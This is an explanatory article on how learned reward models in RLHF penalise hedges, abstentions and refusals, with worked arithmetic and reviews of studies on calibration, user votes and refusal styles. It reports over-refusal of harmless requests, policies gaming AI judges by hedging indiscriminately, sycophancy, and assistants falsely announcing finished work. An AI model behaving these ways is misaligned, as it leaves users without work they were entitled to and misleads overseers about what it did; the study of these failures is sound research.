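# Refusals, hedges and other low-scored safe behaviours under learned reward models

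## What does it mean for training to under-produce a behaviour?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text and are later trained to act as assistants. In that later stage, known as post-training, developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, on judgements of which answers are better. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although other models now supply much of the feedback. One worry is that it may discourage answers that matter for safety but may not please the reader. If a cautious answer scores lower than a bold one, training makes the cautious answer rarer, even when the situation calls for caution.

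These behaviours take several forms. An assistant refuses when it declines a request because meeting it could do harm, such as a request for instructions on culturing a dangerous pathogen at home. It abstains when it declines to answer because it doesn't know, as when it replies "I don't know" to a question about the birthday of an obscure medieval miller. It hedges when it gives an answer but marks it as uncertain ("probably 1931, but I'm not certain"). An assistant told to delete "the old files" can ask which files count as old before it deletes any. A coding assistant can report that two of twelve tests still fail, instead of announcing that the job is done.

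All of these behaviours give the user less than a confident answer would appear to, so a judge who compares answers quickly might mark them down. Whether judges do this has to be tested, but if they do, we can work out the effect on the behaviours mostly by arithmetic.

### From judgements to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the early three-step recipe with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers. They then collect preference data, which consists of pairs of outputs to the same prompt and a record of which one a person or a model judged better. InstructGPT used comparisons from 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that gives each output a single score. Finally, the model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning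 algorithm shifts probability towards those that scored well. The model being trained is called the policy, and can be pictured as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before reinforcement learning began.

Training recipes have grown considerably since then. Tülu 3, a fully documented open recipe, used about a million preference pairs, and several 2026 systems train separate specialists, then distil them into one model. Preference learning is now one of several components, but it still turns judgements into scores in the same basic way.

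That link is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead means A wins 73% of comparisons, and a two-point lead means 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

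This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every output on a prompt changes nothing, so a "low-scored" behaviour is always one that scores below its alternatives on the same prompt. The size of the gap reflects how consistently raters chose one output over another, which can be a poor guide to how much they cared. Some raters mark their preference on an eight-level scale, but as Lambert notes, developers reduce the mark to a win or loss before they train on it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, object that this gives the same label to a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence. If every rater always finds the hedged answer very slightly worse than the plain one, the plain answer wins every comparison and the fitted gap grows large, even though nobody minded the hedge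 much.

### Scores set by hand

Rewards can also come from a fixed weighting scheme, in which the designer sets the scores or weights before training, for example +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Such schemes suit mathematics or programming questions whose answers a program can check against a known solution. Developers often use both kinds of reward to train the same model. Lambert describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 finished training with a round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with preference-based reward models. Anyone can read the score for abstaining in a fixed scheme because the designer chose it, but in a learned reward model that score is implicit in many thousands of comparisons and has to be measured.

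### How a lower score becomes a lower frequency

Developers rarely want the policy to chase the score without restraint, because the reward model is only a proxy for quality. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence: sample outputs from the new policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy, and average. Training then maximises

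average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes β as the rate of exchange between the two terms, since it fixes how much extra reward justifies a given departure.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the optimal policy gives an output y the probability

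(reference probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign, so that the task is to minimise the average of log(policy / reference) − reward/β. Fold the reward into the logarithm and add and subtract log Z. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above, less a constant that no choice of policy can affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution.

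Suppose that hedged answers make up 20% of the reference policy's outputs on a prompt, and that each scores one point below the plain answers. With β = 1, the weight on hedged answers falls from 0.20 to 0.20 × exp(−1), or 0.074, while the weight on plain answers stays at 0.80. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to one, 8.4% of answers are hedged. With β = 0.25, the exponent becomes −4, the weight on hedged answers falls to 0.0037, and about 0.5% of answers are hedged after rescaling.

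At β = 1, training divides the odds of a hedge by the ratio in which raters favoured the plain answer, here 73 to 27. At β = 0.25, it divides them by the fourth power of that ratio. A small β therefore nearly eliminates hedges even when raters only mildly prefer the plain answer, as the following figures show for the same 20% starting point.

| Score gap | Comparisons the plain answer wins | Hedges left at β = 1 | at β = 0.25 | at β = 0.05 |
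|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 17% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 8.4% | 0.5% | under one in a billion |
| 2 | 88% | 3.3% | 0.008% | effectively none |

At β = 0.05, a 55 to 45 split among raters, which looks like near-indifference, suppresses a behaviour as much as a 73 to 27 split does at β = 0.25. The value of β means little on its own, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

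The KL penalty only weakly protects a behaviour that the reference policy already had, because of the direction in which developers usually measure the divergence. It penalises the new policy heavily for favouring outputs that the reference policy almost never produced, but only lightly for dropping something the reference policy used to do. In the example, giving up hedges altogether adds log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, to the divergence and 0.2 to the average reward. At β = 1 the penalty slightly exceeds the gain, so some hedging survives. At β = 0.25 the penalty falls to 0.06, which does little to preserve the hedges. If the divergence were measured the other way, from the reference policy to the new one, the penalty for eliminating hedges completely would be infinite.

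A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can do this each time a user asks something, or they can fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that rejection sampling typically uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. If a hedged answer always scores below a plain one, a hedge is selected only when all n candidates are hedged. If the reference policy hedges 20% of the time and n = 4, that happens 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time.

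Best-of-n uses only the rank of each output, so a hedge that loses by a hundredth of a point is selected as rarely as one that loses by ten points. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The chance that an output wins is pⁿ − qⁿ, where p is the share of reference outputs that score no higher than it and q is the share that score strictly lower. If the hedges were at the top of the ranking instead of the bottom, best-of-4 would raise their share from 20% to 59%. If they filled a band with 30% of outputs below them and 50% above, their share would fall to 5.4%.

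Beirami and colleagues studied how far best-of-n moves a model from its reference policy, but one of their examples also applies to lost behaviours. In it, two outcomes are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scored outcome with probability 1/2ⁿ, which soon becomes negligible as n grows, yet the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. A developer who watches the divergence for signs of trouble could see a small, stable number while a behaviour disappears.

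The effect also depends on how common the behaviour was at the outset, in a different way for each method. Selection sharply reduces rare behaviours but has a fairly small effect on dominant ones. If the reference policy hedges on a prompt 90% of the time, perhaps because the answer really is uncertain, a one-point gap reduces hedging to 77% at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.25. Best-of-4 reduces it to 66%.

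These figures describe the optimum, which actual training only approximates, and some of the departures make low-scored outputs even rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy retains only the top-scoring responses among those the reference policy could produce. Most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty, according to Lambert, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent works that report better performance with β set to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that with small β, the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training tends to drift towards a handful of acceptable outputs. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction, so it gives reason to worry that low-scored outputs will become rarer than the figures imply, but little indication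 of how much rarer.

### A rate means nothing without a target

So far the example shows that hedges became rarer, but not that they became too rare. The reference policy's 20% is not necessarily the right rate. If that policy hedged about things it reliably got right, a fall to 8.4% could be an improvement.

Training under-produces a behaviour when the model shows it less often than a stated target requires on the prompts that call for it. For example, a model that always knows the answer should never abstain, so an abstention rate of zero is right for it, but a weaker model with the same rate is guessing when it doesn't know. The proper rate of abstention falls as models learn more, so a decline from one model generation to the next does not by itself prove under-production.

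A model can abstain at the right overall rate and still under-produce abstention. Suppose it faces 1,000 questions, can answer 950 reliably, and should abstain on the other 50. If it abstains 50 times, but only on questions it could have answered reliably, its overall rate is the correct 5%. Yet it never abstained where it should have, and it also withheld 50 reliable answers.

A model can likewise refuse harmless requests while complying with dangerous ones. Over-refusal means declining requests that should have been met. In Lambert's example, a user asked an early chat model how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task, and the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Such a model could still comply with a dangerous request phrased in more innocent words, and counting its refusals would still make it look cautious.

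Lambert lists hedging and over-refusal among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, which suggests that some training increased these behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which learned rewards reduce caution. Lambert attributes the over-refusals to the guidelines under which developers collected their data and to deployment choices such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), rather than to the training method. The exponential formula amplifies whatever scores high, so safe behaviours become more or less common depending on whether they tend to score higher or lower than the responses they are compared with.

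To say that training under-produces a behaviour, one needs a target to compare against, and setting that target is often the hard part. For abstention and hedging, it can be based on how often the model's answers are right, which can be measured. For refusals, it depends on a judgement about which requests are harmful, and reasonable people disagree about that. Developers publish documents that describe intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but Lambert observes that outsiders have little means of checking how such a document translates into the instructions that raters receive.

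### Ignored, underweighted or penalised

People who say a reward "discourages" a behaviour may mean any of three things, which have different remedies. This section considers prompts that warrant a hedge and keeps the 20% starting rate and β = 1.

If adding or removing a hedge doesn't change the reward, the exponential formula preserves the proportions of the reference policy, so a model that hedged 20% of the time before training still hedges 20% of the time afterwards. If the target is 60%, the model under-produces hedges even though training did not reduce the rate, because nothing in the reward would raise it.

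In practice, hedges may fare worse than the formula predicts. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of hedged and plain answers earns the same average reward, and nothing holds the model to its original mixture. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a narrow set of outcomes to maximising average reward itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum of the penalised objective can also be a concentrated distribution, notably when β is low or when many outputs earn equal reward. Neither paper shows that hedges in particular would be lost. Separately, economists expect unmeasured work to be neglected because it competes with measured work for effort.

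Underweighting is less obvious because the reward does favour the behaviour, and training may even make it more common. Suppose a warranted hedge earns 0.2 points and its share rises from 20% to 23%. If it had earned the 2 points implied by the designer's target, its share would have reached 65%. Anyone who compared the model before and after training would correctly report that hedging had increased, even though it was still far below the target.

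Perhaps more often, the reward favours a safe behaviour but favours a competing one more. Suppose it gives half a point for candour about uncertainty and a point and a half for sounding direct. If a typical answer earns only one of these, the hedged answer scores one point lower. Lambert describes something close to this in discussing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He writes that preference data can overweight support and confidence relative to accuracy and appropriate uncertainty.

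A reward penalises hedging if adding a hedge lowers the score of an otherwise identical answer. Training then reduces the share of hedged answers from 20%, even on prompts where the target share is higher. More optimisation makes this shortfall worse, and so does more data from the same raters, because the reward model only learns to predict their dislike of hedging more accurately.

These cases can produce the same final frequency. With β = 1, a hedge rate of 8.4% could result from a one-point penalty for hedging, or from a half-point credit for hedging outweighed by a 1.5-point credit for directness. To find out whether a reward model penalises hedges, researchers need to compare its scores for the same answer with and without the hedge. This test works less well for refusals and abstentions. One can add "I think" to a sentence without changing anything else, but replacing "I don't know"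 with an answer changes more than one thing. If "I don't know" scores lower, the reward model may be penalising the admission of ignorance, the missing content, or just the short length. Hahami and colleagues list a bias towards long answers among the failures of reward models.

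## Do reward models score hedged answers below plain ones?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared how five public reward models score the same answers with and without a hedge. The plain version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Four of the models are recent, including the leader on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model ranks the best answer first. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on the language model DeBERTa. About 27,000 test questions came from four sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench).

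Fein and colleagues hold that a reward model with some competence at a task should order the four possible answers like this:

correct ≥ correct with a hedge ≥ wrong with a hedge ≥ wrong

A correct answer stated plainly is the most useful, and a wrong answer stated plainly is the most harmful because nothing warns the reader to check it. A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The ordering allows ties, so a reward model that ignored hedges completely would satisfy it.

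Overall, all five reward models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Averaged over the models and question sets, the hedged version scored higher in only 17% of comparisons. For the leaderboard's top model on the mathematics questions, the figure was 0.7%. The only exception was the Allen Institute for AI's reward model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

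The penalty was often large enough to outweigh correctness. Fein and colleagues write that accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when only the correct answer was hedged. Their breakdown by model shows that these are percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest of the recent models. The reward models scored correct answers above wrong ones roughly 66% of the time when both were plain, but only 44% of the time, which is below chance, when only the correct answer was hedged.

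Reward models usually score a correct answer lower when it is hedged, even when their own scores imply that the answer is probably wrong and a hedge should look appropriate. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the plain correct answer above the plain wrong one. Where it did, it scored the correct answer higher without a hedge 92% of the time. Where it didn't, the figure was still 81%. For the top model on MMLU, the two figures were 99.7% and 98.6%, so its penalty for hedging hardly depended on how it ranked the two answers.

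Length may explain some of the effect, since the hedge adds seven words and the recent reward models tend to give long-winded answers lower scores. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the DeBERTa model also penalised hedges even though it strongly favours long answers. A more serious limitation is that Fein and colleagues tested only one wording, which expresses considerable doubt, on questions with short, checkable answers. A reward model might give a smaller penalty to "probably", or to caveats in a long medical explanation.

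### Removing the hedge from the score

The same researchers tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model first converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its final layer converts the activation into a score. Fein and colleagues collected activations for several hundred hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges. They averaged each group, subtracted the plain average from the hedged one, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. For any new answer with activation h, they then compute

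h − (p·h)p

where p·h measures how far the activation extends along the hedging direction. The final layer scores what remains.

This removes a uniform penalty because the two averages differ only along p, so they coincide once that component is gone. If the final layer is linear, as it usually is, hedged and plain answers then receive the same average score on the examples used to find p. A hedge can still raise or lower an individual answer's score, and those remaining differences may reflect how doubtful the answer is.

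The results fit this explanation. The figures below are simple averages over the five models and four question sets.

| Outcome | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | 17% | 60% |
| Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | 44% | 66% |
| Plain correct answer beats hedged correct answer, where the model ranked the plain answers correctly | 92% | 65% |
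| Plain correct answer beats hedged correct answer, where the model ranked the plain answers wrongly | 81% | 40% |

After the repair, reward models tended to favour plain wording when they could identify the correct answer and hedged wording when they couldn't. Adding a hedge also no longer made correct answers lose their lead over wrong ones. However, the scores still fall well short of the required ordering. The repair weakened the proper preference for plain correct answers, which now score below their hedged versions about a third of the time, and 40% of plain wrong answers still score above their hedged versions.

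The repair had little effect on general ability. Fein and colleagues report average accuracy on RewardBench 2 of 70.1% both before and after it, although their figures for individual models imply a fall to 69.8%. The measured change is more informative than their statistical test, which rules out only a loss of five points or more, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The repair's effect also carried over to RewardBench 2's more varied prompts. In the 257 cases where the repair changed which answer scored highest, GPT-5.1 rated the new top answer as more uncertain than the old one, at 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale.

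Removing too much of the confidence directions can destroy useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell almost to zero for every recent model. The right correction therefore differs between reward models, and developers would need answers of known correctness to find it. Fein and colleagues trained no policy on the corrected scores, so it isn't known how much more a policy would hedge, or whether it would hedge where it should.

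### Where the penalty comes from

Evidence of the penalty dates back at least to *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the DeBERTa-based reward model that Fein and colleagues later tested, using questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and 30 common ways of opening a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that a plain opening would beat a hedged one in more than 99% of comparisons.

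That test overstates the penalty in normal use because its replies contained only an opening, such as "I think it's", and no answer. It therefore couldn't show whether the penalty depends on correctness. When Fein and colleagues gave the same reward model complete wrong answers, the plain version outscored the hedged one only 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the question set. In the earlier test, emphatic openings also scored below plain ones, by more than half as much as hedged openings did. This suggests that the reward model penalised any comment on confidence, though it penalised doubt most.

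Zhou and colleagues traced the penalty for hedging to the human choices in four public datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty.

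The annotators' choices can explain only the direction of the reward model's penalty, not its size, because a 9% difference in how often they choose two kinds of text corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of less than 0.2 points. The texts also differed in more than their hedges. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of language models, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Annotators who cared only about correctness would therefore have rejected hedged answers more often, and a reward model fitted to their choices could have learned to treat a hedge as a sign of a bad answer. This can be a reasonable way to guess which answer is better, but it is harmful as a training signal because the policy can raise its score by deleting the hedge without correcting the error.

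Language models that stand in for human raters can have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges. In one task, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct. Hedging should not affect that judgment, but Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly and only 48% when they were hedged. For the much larger Llama-3-70B, the rates were 95% and 92%. Larger judges were less sensitive to hedging, so these results may exaggerate the problem in current judges.

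Human judges in the same study went by correctness and largely ignored the hedges. This may be consistent with the findings on annotators. Checking an answer against a reference is a narrower task than choosing the better of two replies overall, so tone has less room to influence the result. If that explains the difference, developers could reduce the penalty for hedging by asking raters about correctness separately.

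### When a hedge deserves a lower score

A reward model should sometimes score a hedged answer below a plain one. If the answer is correct, the hedge may send the reader off to check something that needed no checking. Suppose that a plain answer deserves a points more than a hedged one when it is correct, and b points less when it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the plain version deserves the higher average score only when

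q × a > (1 − q) × b, or equivalently q > b / (a + b)

If a confident error does three times as much harm as an unnecessary hedge, a plain answer should outscore a hedged one only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct. A reward model often can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but its penalty for hedging should shrink as the answer becomes more doubtful, and eventually become a bonus. The models that Fein and colleagues tested were flawed because their penalty stayed much the same regardless of how doubtful the answer was.

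Zhou and colleagues gave 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on 89% of emphatic replies, 86% of plain ones and 10% of hedged ones. They thus treat a plain statement almost like an emphatic one, so removing a hedge from a wrong answer makes them much more likely to rely on it.

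Zhou and colleagues then had people play 50 rounds and showed them whether each answer was correct. For one group, the system occasionally gave confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. This group chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds, and only 86% of the time in the calibrated rounds that followed. For another group, the system instead hedged unnecessarily on correct answers. That group chose correctly 66% of the time at first, but 98% once the hedges became reliable. Overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage, which a rater comparing two replies to a single question cannot see.

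How much a hedge helps depends on which statement it qualifies. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges placed exactly on the AI system's mistakes cut users' acceptance of those mistakes from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of its correct statements did not change significantly. When the system used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and they had no significant effect on acceptance. A policy that hedged more often but no more accurately might therefore help users very little.

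A policy can also exploit a reward by hedging indiscriminately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a penalty to stop the policy from gaming an AI judge this way. Each caption gets an allowance of hedges that grows with its length, and each hedge beyond the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%. Five excess hedges cut it by 39%. The allowance leaves room for occasional doubt, but the penalty applies whether or not the excess hedges are warranted, so an honest caption of an ambiguous image could lose points.

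### From the reward model to the trained model

A biased reward model matters only if the policy learns from the bias. According to the exponential formula, the low scores should make hedges rarer. Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this in finished models. In 2023 they put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt didn't ask the model to express confidence, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, a statement of confidence or both, 20% of answers contained emphatic markers and 14% contained hedges. Of the emphatic answers, 47% were wrong.

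Such errors have remained common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (11%), but a hedge was still a poor guide to which answers to doubt.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, because these counts don't show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers produced more hedges than emphatic markers, while the version trained with RLHF produced more emphatic markers than hedges. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal, but the comparison was between the base model and a version that had undergone both fine-tuning and RLHF, so it can't separate their effects. A reversal could also come from added emphasis with no loss of hedges. The finding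 fits the idea that learned rewards suppress hedging, but one model family is weak evidence for it.

In a more controlled test, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in that score, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher one, whether the response was good or bad.

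Leng and colleagues then trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In one run, they used an ordinary reward model and added a request for a confidence score to some of the training prompts. The resulting Llama3-8B model almost never expressed low confidence. When it had to answer GSM8K questions without written reasoning, it got 10.5% right, and its expected calibration error was 89.5%. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The accuracy and error add up to 100%, as they would if the model claimed full confidence every time. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, they add up to 99.7%, compared with 92.6% before reinforcement learning, which is too low for a model that always claimed full confidence.

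The researchers proposed two remedies. PPO-M changes the reward model before policy training begins. It takes existing preference pairs and makes two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. It then fine-tunes the reward model to minimise

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of the better response and lowers the score of the worse one. It requires no answer key, because it treats the raters' choice as a stand-in for correctness. A response can lose a comparison and still be correct, however, so some of these labels teach the wrong lesson.

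PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during policy training. It removes the confidence statement from a response, obtains a score r for the rest, and computes

reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and m is a running average of recent scores. If m is 1, a good answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 1.8 with a confidence of 0.2. A poor answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 with high confidence and 0.2 with low confidence. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

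Under this formula, an answer given with zero confidence earns m however good or bad it is, so the model can avoid a poor score. With full confidence, the reward is 2r − m, which doubles its distance from m. Because the reward is linear in s, the best choice is full confidence when the answer is expected to score above average and zero confidence otherwise. PPO-C thus gives no incentive to report 70% confidence honestly, unlike proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, one of the schemes compared in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026).

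Both remedies nevertheless reduced calibration error. The following percentages are for Llama3-8B, again without written reasoning; SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 9.3 | 20.8 |
| PPO | 88.4 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 89.5 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| PPO-M | 83.9 | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| PPO-C | 80.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

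Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in these results its calibration error rose only on GSM8K. It fell on the other two sets, largely because the model answered more questions correctly. Comparing PPO-M with PPO with confidence prompts gives better evidence of the reward model's influence, since the two runs used the same training prompts but different reward models. Replacing the reward model nearly halved the error on CommonsenseQA. General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

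Calibration error can fall simply because a model has become less confident about everything. Leng and colleagues therefore also report the probability that a random correct answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA the value was 0.59 before reinforcement learning, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. On SciQ both remedies did worse than ordinary PPO. Both did better only on GSM8K, where they reached 0.57 and 0.53 from a starting point of 0.52. Correcting the reward made the models express more doubt, but on two of these three question sets it did not make their confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

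## Do raters and reward models score refusals below answers?

Researchers compare refusals with other replies to the same request because a refusal, unlike a hedge, can't be added to an answer. The largest set of these comparisons comes from ordinary users.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two chatbots, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

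The classifier separates refusals from disclaimers, which raise a concern but then attempt the task. Both refusals and disclaimers can be ethical or technical. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or improper. In a technical refusal, it cites a limitation, such as having no access to current gold prices, so the response is closer to an abstention.

| Kind of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
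|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users seem to mind a missing answer much more than an ethical disclaimer. Pasch controlled for the chatbots involved, the length of both replies and how closely each reply matched the prompt. An ethical disclaimer lowered a reply's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21 and an ethical refusal by 37. Refusals are usually short, but these estimates suggest that users also dislike them for other reasons.

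The penalty was smaller when the request was plainly objectionable. Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation filter over the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds, and it flagged only 30%. Many of the rest were requests for jokes or for help cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of comparisons and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Where the filter flagged a prompt as illicit, refusals won 15% and lost 34%. Refusals of prompts flagged as violent were an exception, winning 5% and losing 57%, although that category covers much legal material, such as fiction.

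These figures may slightly overstate users' tolerance of refusals on illicit prompts. About half of those comparisons ended in a tie, perhaps because both chatbots refused. Pasch's breakdown by prompt doesn't account for the other chatbot's response, so refusals may have lost less often partly because the other chatbot answered less often.

Even the smaller penalty could matter in training. Suppose a developer drops the ties and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the remaining votes. On illicit prompts, refusals lost 34 times for every 15 wins, which implies a score gap of log(34/15), or about 0.8 points. On unflagged prompts the gap is log(55/7), or about 2.1 points. If the reference policy refuses 90% of illicit requests, a gap of 0.8 lowers the refusal rate to 80% at β = 1 and to 25% at β = 0.25. The real gap between refusals and answers is probably wider, because comparisons between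 two refusals bring the totals closer to an even split.

Arena voters also judge the responses to their own requests. Someone who asks for help with a scam wants the help, and the intended victim doesn't vote. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour what requesters want, which is a poor guide to how often a chatbot should refuse dangerous prompts.

Developers still have commercial reasons to care about these votes. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a London School of Economics study, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from the same website, later renamed LMArena. They fitted a discrete-choice model, which infers how much people value each option from their choices. Their model covers both whether users make risky requests and which chatbot they think responds best, given that it might refuse. Proprietary chatbots gave better responses and had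 larger market shares, but they also refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source chatbots to compete for users with risky requests. A developer whose chatbot refuses more than its rivals can therefore expect to lose some of those users. The study draws on the same pool of voters as Pasch's, so it doesn't independently confirm that people in general dislike refusals.

### Ratings of five ways to respond

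Refusals vary in how much they offer the user. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The requests sounded harmless, like "How can I check someone's academic achievements?" Participants adopted either a benign motive, such as vetting a job candidate, or a malicious one, such as breaking into a university's database.

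GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, using five strategies. Full compliance answers the question. Partial compliance gives general information without usable detail, and doesn't mention that anything was left out. Redirection declines but offers something related, an explained refusal declines and gives a reason, and a direct refusal only declines.

The table shows average satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The last two columns, calculated from the coefficients Zheng and colleagues report, show how far below full compliance participants rated each strategy on ethical appropriateness.

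| Strategy | Satisfaction | Shortfall in appropriateness, benign motive | Shortfall in appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | – | – |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

As in the Arena, the penalty for refusing shrank when the refusal had a better justification, but did not disappear. Participants playing a malicious role still rated full compliance as more appropriate than any form of refusal.

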